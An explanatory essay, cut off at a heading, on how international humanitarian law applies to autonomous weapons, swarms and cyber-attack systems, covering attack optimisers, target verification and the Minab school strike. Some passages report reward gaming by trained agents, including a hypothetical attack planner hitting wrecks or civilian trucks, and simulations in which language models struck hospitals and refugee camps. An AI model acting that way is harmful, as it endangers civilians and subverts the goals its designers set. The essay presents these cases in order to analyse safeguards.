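# What autonomous swarms, saturation attacks and cyber weapons must establish before they strike

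## The decision to attack and the law that applies to it

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Most of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Articles 48 to 58 cover what an attacker may strike and how much care the attacker must take to protect civilians. They apply to machines that pick their own targets as they do to any other weapon, although none of them mentions such machines.

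An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A swarm is a group of uncrewed systems that coordinate and divide tasks among themselves. In a saturation attack, the attacker sends more weapons or decoys at a defence than the defence can engage at once. An autonomous cyber-attack system is software that chooses and carries out the steps of an intrusion or a damaging cyber operation without a human approving each step. These categories overlap only partly. Some swarms wait for an operator's approval before every strike, and a saturation attack can consist entirely of missiles whose targets people chose the day before.

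A legitimate attack is one that is lawful under IHL and ordered by someone with the authority to do so. Proof of legitimacy means evidence good enough to act on, which is much less than mathematical certainty.

### Autonomous weapons in use now

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Their working definition is close to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and both are based on what the weapon does after a person activates it. According to the ICRC's position paper, which has the same main title, the weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radar emissions, and it strikes when the readings match a target profile, the set of sensor-readable features that mark something as a target. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence.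 A landmine fits the definition because a footstep sets it off and nobody has chosen that particular victim.

According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against incoming missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. They mostly use them where there are no civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. A familiar example is the close-in weapon system, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they reach a ship. Mines are an exception, because armies have laid them with far fewer restrictions. The harm this caused led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

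The ICRC gives no counts to support "typically" and "almost all", and its summary helps its case for a treaty that would turn this restrained practice into binding law. Outsiders cannot easily check the summary because, as the Turkish news outlet Anews reports, public information does not always establish how far humans took part in particular attacks. The ICRC itself sees the restraint loosening as militaries bring AI into targeting, develop swarms and acquire munitions that search for a wider range of targets. No dedicated treaty exists yet, and existing IHL applies in the meantime. At a review conference in late 2026, states gave a group of governmental experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument whose legal form is undecided.

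### From plan to impact

In an attack on an enemy air-defence radar, intelligence staff locate the radar, planners choose a weapon and a time, a commander decides whether to attack, and somebody launches the weapon. Activation is the moment after which the system needs no further human input to select and engage targets. Commit time is the last moment at which a person or the system can still withhold the force or the damaging code. Impact is the moment the effect occurs. With a rifle, all three moments fall within about a second. Boulanin and colleagues class autonomous weapons as time-delay weapons because there can be a substantial lag between the decision to use force and its effect.

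If the weapon is a guided missile, a person has already picked the radar, so there is no activation in the strict sense. Commit time, the crew's last chance to withhold the attack, is the release if the missile has no link back to the aircraft, and just before impact if the crew can still steer it. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, describes a case from a NATO press briefing of April 1999. A pilot attacking a radar noticed after launch that a church stood near the site and steered the weapon into the woods, where it exploded harmlessly.

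A loitering munition circles over an area until its sensors pick up something that fits the profile of a radar. Suppose the operator activates it at noon and it dives at 12:40. At noon nobody knows which radar it will hit, or whether it will hit anything. If the operator has a video feed and an abort button, the human commit time comes during the dive. If the enemy jams the link, or the munition never had one, the human commit time is noon. For the next 40 minutes, only the munition's own checks can stop the strike, such as a rule to break off when the signal no longer matches.

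A swarm of thirty such munitions has one activation but may have thirty commit times. The units share what they detect and hand tasks to one another, so a unit that has lost its target may take over a neighbour's. An operator who wants to call off the attack has to reach every unit that has not yet struck, and an abort order that gets through to only twenty-six of the thirty leaves four strikes under way. If the plan is to saturate the defences around the radar, the units have to arrive close together. The last chances to withhold the strikes then also fall close together, and one person could hardly review thirty targets in that time.

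A cyber operation can stretch the same sequence over months. An operator breaks into the network that controls the radar's power supply, installs damaging code and leaves. If the code waits for a command, commit time is when the operator sends it. If a timer or some condition on the machine triggers the code, installation may be the last point at which a human can stop it, unless the operator has kept a way back in. Without that access, only a check inside the code, such as whether it has reached the intended controller, can stop it. With an autonomous cyber-attack system, the human may make the decision even earlier, before anyone knows which machines the software will pass through. Impact is the loss of power, assuming that the operation legally counts as an "attack". Lawyers dispute whether cyber operations do.

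"Commit time" and "legitimacy proof" are descriptive labels with no legal standing. Additional Protocol I uses the verbs plan, decide upon, launch, cancel and suspend, which distinguish between people by what they are in a position to do. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack*, an entry in its online casebook, lists cancelling a prohibited attack as a general duty, then adds further duties for those who plan or decide upon the attack. Quéguiner reads the duty to cancel or suspend as falling mainly on those who carry out the attack, since they may see what the planners could not.

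Planners can also suspend or cancel an attack after it has begun. On 14 April 1999, after NATO aircraft had already struck a convoy in Yugoslavia several times, planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large columns. They suspended the attacks for more than twenty minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and cancelled the attacks when it found civilian vehicles among the military ones. Quéguiner adds that stopping did not clear the planners of liability, because they should have had these doubts before the first wave. After commit time, when no person or system can withhold the force, the attack can no longer be cancelled.

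### The rules in Additional Protocol I

Article 49(1) of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (official text, ICRC) defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Defensive fire is therefore an attack, including each time a ship's automatic gun fires at an enemy aircraft. The article does not specify when an attack begins. The ICRC holds that it begins when the weapon is activated, but others disagree.

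Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first condition by nature. A hotel may meet it by use while troops are sleeping there, and stop meeting it when they leave. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian (Article 50(1)) and that a house, school or place of worship is not serving the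 enemy's military action (Article 52(3)).

Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not aim at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon or method that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires. The ICRC gives the example of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon against enemy troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it too. Article 51(5)(a) also classes as indiscriminate any bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one.

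The proportionality rule appears in Article 51(5)(b), which treats disproportionate attacks as indiscriminate, and in Article 57(2)(a)(iii), which instructs planners not to launch them. Incidental harm is death, injury or damage to civilians or civilian objects from an attack on a military objective. Some incidental harm is lawful, but an attack is unlawful if the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on the harm that results. The words "concrete and direct" exclude speculative gains, but the treaty gives no figure for "excessive".

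Article 57 sets out the precautions in attack. Its first paragraph requires constant care for civilians in all military operations, which Quéguiner reads as including troop movements and manoeuvres before any shot is fired. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, and must not launch a disproportionate attack. As an example of choosing a method, Quéguiner cites the 1991 Gulf War, when pilots were advised to attack urban bridges along their length so that a bomb dropped too early or too late would fall in the river and miss the houses. The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it, and, where several objectives offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least.

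The United States and Israel never joined Additional Protocol I, but customary law still binds them. Customary law consists of rules that arise from the general practice of states when states accept that practice as law. Boulanin and colleagues describe many of the treaty rules on attacks as custom that binds every party to an armed conflict, including a civil war. How closely custom follows the treaty is less settled. At the Sanremo round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), a speaker connected with the Israel Defense Forces, speaking in a personal capacity, accepted that custom requires certain precautions in attack but said that states disagree about the exact scope and phrasing of the customary rule compared with Article 57.

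Much of Article 57 depends on the meaning of "feasible". The ICRC takes it to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military factors. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber warfare, applies the same standard to cyber operations with effects on land. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, an entry in an online cyber law toolkit, places the precautionary duties on everyone who plans, decides on or carries out the attack.

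These are duties of conduct, so an attacker who checked everything that could feasibly be checked and still hit the wrong building has not broken the rule for that reason alone. According to Quéguiner, a commander need not own advanced reconnaissance equipment but must use the best means reasonably available, must seek more information when in doubt, and may attack only when convinced that the target is military. Bombing on a mere suspicion is itself a violation. It seems to follow that an attack based on a guess is unlawful even if the building turns out to be full of soldiers.

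### Four things to establish

While an attack can still be stopped, someone must therefore establish where civilians are, that the target is lawful, that the expected civilian harm is not excessive, and that the attack falls within a valid authority.

Whether a target is lawful depends on what it is and does. Establishing this includes individuation, which means confirming that the object in the weapon's path is the same one that somebody earlier found to be a lawful target. Where civilians are is a separate question, because even a perfect identification of a tank does not show who is standing behind it. Proportionality depends on the answers to both questions and on a further judgement. Quéguiner imagines a tank driver ordered to fire on a bridge that is a proper military objective. Before the first salvo, the driver sees that a crowd of fleeing civilians has taken refuge underneath. Although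 the bridge remains a lawful target, attacking it may now be disproportionate.

Authority is separate from lawfulness because an attack can have either without the other. The driver's orders are valid, but they do not excuse an unlawful attack, and in Quéguiner's view the driver must at least hold fire until the civilians can leave or a superior has confirmed the order in light of the new facts. An attack can also be lawful but unauthorised, as when a munition hits a genuine enemy radar, with no civilians nearby, but outside the area or after the time its commander allowed. Bounded authority is permission to attack within limits on target, place, time, quantity and effect, and whoever gave it can withdraw it.

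Each of the four is a condition that an attack must meet before it proceeds, and no gain elsewhere can outweigh a failure to meet it. Proportionality involves weighing harm against advantage, but the result is still a yes or a no. Designers build or train software that plans attacks by optimising to maximise a quantity called the objective function. Unless they add the four conditions separately, a high enough score on one term of that function can make up for a low score on another.

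## What an attack optimiser maximises and what it leaves out

Operations researchers have worked on a simple version of attack planning since the 1950s. In the weapon-target assignment problem, a planner has a stock of weapons and a list of targets, and decides how many weapons of each type to send against each target. The usual aim is to destroy as much target value as possible:

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{j} V_j\left(1-\prod_{i}(1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}\right)$$

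Here $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the chance that one weapon of type $i$ destroys it, and $x_{ij}$ is the number of such weapons the planner sends at it. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) gives the same formula in different notation and adds the condition that the planner cannot use more weapons than are in stock.

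In the formula, one weapon misses with probability $1-p_{ij}$. If the shots are independent, multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that every weapon misses, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance that at least one hits. If each weapon has a 0.5 chance of hitting a target worth 10, the target contributes 5 points when the planner sends one weapon, 7.5 for two and 8.75 for three. Each extra weapon adds less than the one before, so a good plan spreads weapons across targets. But each still adds something, so a planner who maximises this formula never gains by holding a weapon back.

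Some versions give an economic reason to hold fire. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) minimises the cost of the weapons fired plus the value of the surviving targets. A weapon therefore stays unfired if it costs more than the target value it would remove. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) has no option to hold fire, because its constraints assign every interceptor to exactly one target.

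Attackers may also optimise for penetration, survivability or throughput. Penetration is the chance that weapons get past the defences, and is part of $p_{ij}$ in the formula. Survivability is the share of the attacker's own units that survive the attack. Throughput is the number of targets engaged, or weapons assigned, in a given time. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019), for example, aims to assign as many weapons to targets as possible. Saturation attacks also depend on numbers.

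None of these quantities depends on whether the law allows an attack on target $j$. If a school were on the list with a high value and a high chance of being hit, the optimiser would assign weapons to it just as it would to a radar. Whoever wrote the list assumed that every $j$ is a lawful target, and the calculation does not test that assumption.

The optimisation can include conditions that no score can outweigh. Norkin includes one for targets that the planner must hit almost with certainty. The chance of hitting such a target has to reach a set minimum, whatever happens with the other targets. If each weapon has a 50% chance of hitting and the minimum is 95%, the planner has to send five weapons, because four give only a 94% chance. Five weapons may also do more damage around the target than one, and the model has no term for that damage.

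### Omission, price and gate

Suppose a drone carries one weapon and has found two objects. Object A has a value of 10 and a hit chance of 0.5, and planners are sure it is military. Object B has a value of 8, a hit chance of 0.9 and only a 0.6 chance of being military. Multiplying value by hit chance gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 7.2, so the drone attacks B. The 0.4 chance that B is civilian does not affect the choice, because the designers left it out of the formula.

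They could discount B's score for the doubt about whether it is military. Multiplying the score by 0.6 lowers it to 4.3, and the drone attacks A. But if B's value rises from 8 to 12, its score is 6.5 and the drone attacks B again, even though B is no more likely to be military. The switch comes at a value of about 9.3, above which B's higher value more than offsets the discount.

Multiplying by 0.6 also treats a hit on a civilian object as worth nothing, when it ought to count as a harm. If the designers subtract 10 points for each civilian object hit, B's score at a value of 12 falls to 2.9 and the drone attacks A. But any such penalty only raises the value at which B outscores A, here to about 15.9.

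A gate is a condition that no gain elsewhere can outweigh. If the designers require at least a 0.95 chance that an object is military, the drone may not attack B, whether its value is 12 or 12,000. The 0.95 figure is illustrative, since IHL sets no percentage for how certain an attacker must be. The rule of distinction works like a gate, because no provision of Additional Protocol I lets a large enough gain excuse an attack on something that is not a military objective.

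Gates also have drawbacks. In the example, the gate makes the drone choose an option that scores 5 over one that scores 6.5, and in 60% of such cases B was military. A gate also depends on the estimate it uses. If the drone's image classifier gives an ambulance a 0.97 chance of being military, the ambulance passes the gate as a target.

### Why a second look scores badly

The drone could also fly past B again to find out what it is. Suppose that a second pass would identify B with certainty, that the defences have a 25% chance of shooting the drone down during that pass, and that B is worth 12. Under the plain formula, attacking B at once scores 10.8. Looking first scores only 8.1, because the drone would attack B whatever it saw, so the extra pass only adds a risk of being shot down. Checking a target's status can never raise the score if the formula leaves that status out.

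With the 0.6 weighting, an immediate attack on B scores 6.48. If the drone looks first and survives, it attacks B if B is military and otherwise turns to A, which gives an expected score of 8.48. The 25% risk of loss reduces this to 6.36, so attacking without verification scores slightly higher. If the risk of loss were 10%, looking first would score higher, at 7.6. Weighting the score for doubt therefore favours verification only when the risk of loss is low, which is least likely near active defences.

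The gate rules out attacking B unverified, which had scored higher than checking first. The drone can now attack A for a score of 5 or look at B first for 6.36, so it looks first, even though the risk to the drone is the same as before.

Time pressure has a similar effect. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) uses weapon assignment as a test problem and says the problem typically needs a solution within a few seconds. Mammadov and colleagues designed their method for units that coordinate without a central commander, and treat the number of communication rounds as the most critical thing to reduce. Each round takes time, and radio emissions can reveal where the units are.

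In their system, units bid for targets by exchanging short records. Each record lists the weapon, its proposed and previous targets, the chance of a kill, the cost of the weapon and the expected gain. It has no field for how or when anyone identified the target. A unit that takes over a target from its neighbour therefore gets an identification number and a value, but none of the evidence that the target is lawful. Designers could add such a field, but longer messages would conflict with the aim of transmitting as little as possible.

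### Overestimated targets and misspecified rewards

An optimiser with a well-chosen formula still works from estimates, and the highest estimate is likely to be too high. Suppose a hundred objects are each worth 5, and analysts estimate their values with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the hundred estimates will average about 7.5. An optimiser that attacks the top-ranked object will therefore overestimate its value by about half on average, even though no analyst was biased.

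Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and it gets worse as the number of candidates grows. The top estimate is about 1.5 points too high with ten candidates and about 3.2 with a thousand. If the score also subtracts expected civilian harm, the highest-scoring plan tends to be one for which somebody overestimated the military advantage or underestimated the harm, and both errors make a disproportionate attack look proportionate.

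Analysts can reduce the problem by pulling extreme estimates back towards the average, if they know how large the errors usually are. That is harder when an enemy causes the errors on purpose, for instance with a decoy that looks like an expensive missile launcher. The example above is arithmetic and doesn't show how much the effect matters in real targeting, which is an open question. Norkin mentions earlier work that allows for uncertain probabilities, but in his own models he assumes that values and hit chances are known. Mammadov and colleagues generate both at random in their simulations and then treat them as true.

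Designers can also train a policy, a learned rule for choosing actions, by rewarding it in simulation. Training favours whatever raises the measured reward, which may differ from what the designers intended. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives a small civilian example. A simulated cleaning agent can raise its measured reward by covering dirt so that it no longer shows, or by picking dirt up and never taking it to the bin. Covering dirt takes a single action, which the agent easily finds through random exploration. To clean properly, it must go to the dirt, pick it up, carry it to the bin and drop it in, a sequence it is much less likely to find by chance.

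An attack planner could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its training reward counts the vehicles that a camera reports as destroyed. The planner could raise its reward by hitting wrecks that the camera counts again, or civilian trucks that the camera mistakes for military ones. Finding a vehicle, checking what it is and then attacking it takes more steps, and the checking earns no reward. The paper's remedy for the cleaning agent is to subtract a fixed penalty when it covers dirt or fails to deliver it. The penalty discourages these two shortcuts without ruling them out, and it doesn't cover any that the designers had not already identified. The cleaning example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often trained weapons would behave this way.

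### What published studies include and measure

The objectives in recent papers on weapon assignment often have no term for civilian harm. Norkin's models contain the value of the targets, the chance of hitting them and the cost of the weapons. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* describes practical methods that score each pairing of interceptor and target on relative motion and mission parameters. The two aims in the 2025 test problem are to leave as few targets and use as few weapons as possible.

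Mammadov and colleagues claim in their introduction that better assignment algorithms "minimize collateral damage", but the function they minimise has no term for it, and their experiments do not measure it. In each study they ran sets of 100 simulated problems with random values and kill probabilities and recorded the total assignment cost after each communication round. Their method usually needed one round to reach a cost that the two rival methods only approached after three to six. In problems small enough to solve exactly, it came close to the best possible answer within one or two rounds. These results support the claim that the method is efficient. A precise plan might also spare civilians by using fewer weapons, but the simulations included no civilians, so they could not test this.

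*Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, a 2026 conference paper by Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands, presents an optimiser that focuses on civilian harm. The paper describes 54 situations that combine levels of injury, death, damage to objects and military advantage. Experts had written rules that label each combination proportionate or disproportionate. A genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection, recombination and random mutation, searched for a set of 54 labels that matched the rules. It matched all 54 by generation 120. When Maathuis added psychological harm, the best candidate matched 52 by generation 250, and both mismatches combined medium psychological harm with high military advantage.

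These figures are weak evidence of whether the system would protect anyone. The algorithm earned a point for every label that matched the experts' rules, and the accuracy score counted the same matches. A table of those rules would have scored 54 out of 54 at once. The system also needs a rating of expected injury, such as "medium", which somebody has to establish before the attack. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers had earlier proposed a more ambitious, hypothetical targeting system built around the legal tests of IHL from the start. Their position paper sets out the tests and variables that such a system would need.

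The closest measured comparison of ways to handle harm comes from a video game. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) trained software agents in a version of the shooter Doom to study safe learning, not to develop a weapon. In a task called "Collateral Damage", a stationary agent fires rockets at fast, distant enemies while neutral characters move nearby. It earns reward for eliminating enemies and incurs a cost for harming neutrals. The table gives the average scores per one-minute episode.

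| How training treated harm | Reward, easiest level | Harm cost, easiest level | Reward, hardest level | Harm cost, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 78.6 | 41.1 | 34.9 | 84.4 |
| Subtracted it from the reward | 68.7 | 24.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Held its average to a budget | 43.3 | 5.0 | 14.5 | 5.0 |

Subtracting harm from the reward had very different effects at the two levels. At the easiest, the agent kept most of its reward and still caused more than half the harm. At the hardest, it caused almost no harm but earned almost no reward either. The budget gave much steadier results, at a considerable cost in reward. (The table shows the most reliable of four budget methods that Tomilin and colleagues tested.)

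A budget is still weaker than a gate because it limits average harm. Careful shots can make up for a reckless one, whereas IHL applies to each attack. Training in a game is also easier because the game engine stores which characters are neutral and records every injury, while an armed force would have to find out both.

Language models raise a related problem because they can propose attacks without an explicit formula. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three general-purpose models. In each, one model played six countries over 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a menu of 30. The menu included diplomacy, strikes on military targets, and strikes on a hospital, a refugee camp and other sites that Drinkall classed as civilian.

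At least one country struck a civilian site in about two-thirds of the simulations with Meta's LLaMA-3.1, a third with OpenAI's GPT-4o and a sixth with Google's Gemini-2.5. Expected casualties per strike on civilian or dual-use (both civilian and military) sites rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall derived the casualty figures from a few historical attacks for each type of site and treats them as useful only for comparison. Newer models have replaced all three, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, and military versions might behave differently.

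The menu of options matters more than the exact rates. If Drinkall had removed the five civilian strikes from the menu, the rate would have been zero with the same models. That would have been a gate, and it would have been easy to add because the simulation labelled every option correctly, whereas in war somebody has to supply the labels.

### Fixing lawful targets upstream

Military planners can reply that the optimiser does not need to supply the labels, because it is one part of a longer process in which people decide beforehand what it may attack. Végh (2015) describes the six-phase joint targeting cycle. Staff start with the commander's objectives, develop and prioritise targets, and then work out which weapons suit them. The commander decides and assigns forces, mission planning and execution follow, and the last phase is an assessment of the results. Weapon assignment comes after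 target development, so on this view the formula can omit lawfulness because staff have already checked it.

The philosopher Zając (2023), who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, extends the argument to proportionality. He starts from the legal rule, but his subject is ethics. He argues that software can estimate collateral damage, and that people can sometimes judge hours or days before a strike what military advantage it would bring and what harm would be excessive. Armed forces could use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or have commanders make the proportionality judgement in advance for a particular strike. For conventional battles he also proposes a "price tag", an acceptable level of collateral damage for each type of enemy equipment. Despite its name, the price tag would work as a gate if the weapon had to stay below that level regardless of the military advantage.

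The reply is strongest in air defence, the setting for much of this research. Norkin's models can represent the defence of infrastructure against attack from the air, and there is usually little doubt about a missile on course for a power station. The reply can also hold for attacks on fixed sites if the optimiser cannot add targets to the list, the object at each location is still the one that people approved, and the facts behind the approval have not changed. A noon strike on six radar sites that a commander approved that morning may well meet these conditions.

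An optimiser that chooses how many bombs to drop on an approved bridge also affects how many fall on the houses beside it. The duty to minimise incidental harm applies to that choice too, so someone has to check the finished assignment or limit in advance which weapons, and how many, the optimiser may use against each target.

The reply fails when the system finds its own targets after activation, as loitering munitions and autonomous cyber-attack systems can. People may have approved the target profile or the operation's general aim, but nobody has examined the particular object the system is about to attack. The system put that object on the target list because of a sensor reading or a network scan.

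## Verifying that the target may lawfully be attacked

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, people who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) condenses the required checks into two questions, whether the person or object is a military objective and, if so, whether another rule in the Protocol still forbids the attack. A dam that helps the enemy's forces may be a military objective, but Article 56 generally forbids attacking it if its destruction would release a deadly flood.

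The duty applies to the particular person or object the weapon will hit. Knowing that rocket launchers are military equipment does not verify the target if the vehicle in front of the sensor is a lorry. International judges have also looked for evidence about the specific target. In the Strugar case, over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the trial chamber did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. It looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, the appeals judges refused to treat attacks as lawful just because of the kind of zone they fell in. It seems to follow that a commander who sends a weapon to search an area cannot verify its targets merely by showing that enemy forces are operating there.

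### Four components

Sari divides verification into four components: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target legally, and individuation. Only the legal step appears expressly in the treaty. He derives the others from the meaning of "verify", the rules on doubt and the drafting history.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs a large vehicle under some trees near a village, and analysts suspect it is a rocket launcher. They gather information from whatever sources are available, such as images, intercepted signals and reports from people nearby, to describe the vehicle and its surroundings. This fails if the trees hide the feature needed to identify the vehicle, or if nobody looks for it. Under Denmark's military manual, the information should be of several types, preferably independent of one another.

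Analysts then have to decide how far to trust their information. A photograph may be a week old, two reports may come from the same informant, or the target may be a plywood decoy. This step should produce a level of confidence, and the US Department of Defense lists such a review first among the feasible precautions in its manual. Sari considers the step hard to automate because the credibility of a source often depends on judgements that are hard to reduce to rules.

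Legal characterisation applies the definition of a military objective to those facts. It can fail even when the facts are right, for example if an analyst correctly identifies an army ambulance but lists it as an army vehicle. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) write in *Uncertainty in the law of targeting* that attackers also often neglect the requirement of a definite military advantage. Their example is a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross one day, but destroying it might not affect the enemy's operations at all.

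Individuation means confirming that the person or object in the weapon's path is the approved target. If the approved target is a launcher that drives away, and a milk tanker then parks under the same trees, the strike will hit a civilian vehicle even if every earlier step was correct. For attacks on people, Norway's manual requires the attacker to identify the person again after losing sight of them.

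### From discovery to positive identification

NATO staff spread these components over the targeting cycle. Before looking for particular targets, they set standards for the sensors, such as the largest location error they will accept and the smallest object the sensors must detect. They then find candidate targets. During target development, analysts collect the intelligence on each candidate in a folder and consult legal advisers. Quality control checks whether that intelligence is accurate and current, which corresponds to Sari's reliability assessment. At validation, staff formally decide whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement. The joint force commander later approves a prioritised list, and the attacking units must positively identify each target immediately before they engage it.

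Validation can come days or weeks before the strike, and the staff who do it work from the folder, not the object. The UK's manual requires constant review of target lists, giving the example of a headquarters that may have moved out in the meantime. The Danish and Norwegian manuals likewise state that putting a target on an approved list does not complete the duty to verify. Sari concludes that the attacker completes it only at positive identification, when the approved target and the actual object are compared.

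When a target appears too late for this process, NATO uses a faster one called dynamic targeting. Staff find the target, fix its position, track it, approve the attack and engage, often within a single cell. Continuous tracking replaces the separate identification at the end, because a crew that has never lost sight of a vehicle knows it is the same vehicle. However, staff may know less about the target when they approve the attack.

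Sari cites the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, who observes that positive identification may rest on a single intelligence source that does not show whether the object is a lawful target. A crew can therefore confirm that a building is the one in the target folder even though the folder is wrong.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article that draws on interviews with officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Just Security, a legal analysis site, puts it at 165 or more. People had chosen the target before launch, so this was not a strike by an autonomous weapon.

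The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's classification of the building as a military target dated from that time. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that by about 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military area, and that commercial satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the location as an IRGC facility.

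If this account is right, somebody had gathered the necessary information years earlier. The reliability assessment failed because nobody compared the database entry with the analyst's note or a recent image, so the legal characterisation rested on an outdated fact. The missiles appear to have hit the building that planners had listed, which means individuation probably succeeded and a more accurate weapon would have made no difference.

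The officials also described pressures that made checking less likely. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to finalise each one, and cuts had reduced the staff who work on protecting civilians. Some personnel at US Central Command appear to have expected their targeting software, the Maven Smart System, to detect outdated intelligence among the more than 150 data inputs it combines. Its maker, Palantir, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to a source who spoke to Bloomberg, the company has since built tools to look for facts that would disqualify a target. Any such tool needs access to those facts, and in this case the relevant one was in a different system.

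These details come from unnamed officials. The New York Times had found earlier that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, which is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018. The Pentagon had not released a report on its full investigation by late September 2026.

Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Old data alone would not prove that, because the duty depends on what the attacker could reasonably have checked. But planners had less reason to hurry with a school building than with a mobile launcher, and commercial images already showed the change. Normal practice, according to a description quoted by The Intercept (2026), includes corroborating the target with other intelligence and characterising it as close to real time as possible.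 A UN fact-finding mission went further than Human Rights Watch and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day.

### Radar emissions and learned features

A weapon that finds its own targets takes over part of the verification. How much it verifies, and how reliably, depends on its target profile. Sari compares two configurations, modelled on the Israeli weapons Harpy and SPICE-250.

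The Harpy is a loitering munition for destroying air-defence radars. According to its manufacturer, it compares each radar signal it detects with a stored library of hostile radars, dives at the source of a match, and breaks off the attack if the radar switches off before impact. People have already decided that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, compiled the library and set how close a match must be. The weapon then uses the library to select a particular emitter.

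Verifying the target is a fairly modest share of the work for the Harpy, because it detects the signal that defines its target. An object that emits the signal of a hostile air-defence radar is very likely to be one. The Harpy can still misidentify a target if the enemy sets up a decoy transmitter or if somebody has put the wrong signal in the library. The signal also does not show whether destroying the radar would offer an advantage that day, which it may not if friendly troops have just captured it.

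In standard use, the operator of a SPICE-250 guided bomb picks a type of target and assigns a particular target to each weapon before release. The bomb then uses image recognition to find it. The manufacturer has described automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible future addition. For his second configuration, Sari imagines a similar weapon that makes more of these choices itself. It searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. It classifies the objects it finds, ranks them, divides its attack among them and tracks each one until impact.

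To judge whether a target is lawful, the weapon relies on proxies, which are features that a sensor can detect and that usually indicate a lawful target. A camera can detect a long barrel or tracks, but not whether an army still uses the vehicle. The weapon must also track the right object from selection to impact, which the Harpy hardly needs to do. If it can adjust its own target profile after launch, it may start to change the legal category that people approved.

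Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and is named after the Protocol's article on weapons reviews, uses landmines to show how a proxy can differ from the intended target. An anti-personnel mine might explode under anything that weighs more than 10 kilograms. It is meant for enemy soldiers, but children, farm animals and cars are also heavy enough to set it off. Raising the threshold to 150 kilograms makes the mine suited to vehicles and excludes most people, but a tractor would still trigger it.

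Designers can narrow a target profile, but the weapon will then miss more of the real targets. They also have to find out what else fits the profile. If a weapon recognises vehicles by their engine heat and designers test it only on armoured vehicles, they may tell commanders that it attacks armoured vehicles, when it would also attack a bus. Machine learning makes this even harder, because even the designers may not know which features produce a match, and the objects that the software mistakes for a tank may look nothing like one to a person.

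### How certain an attacker must be

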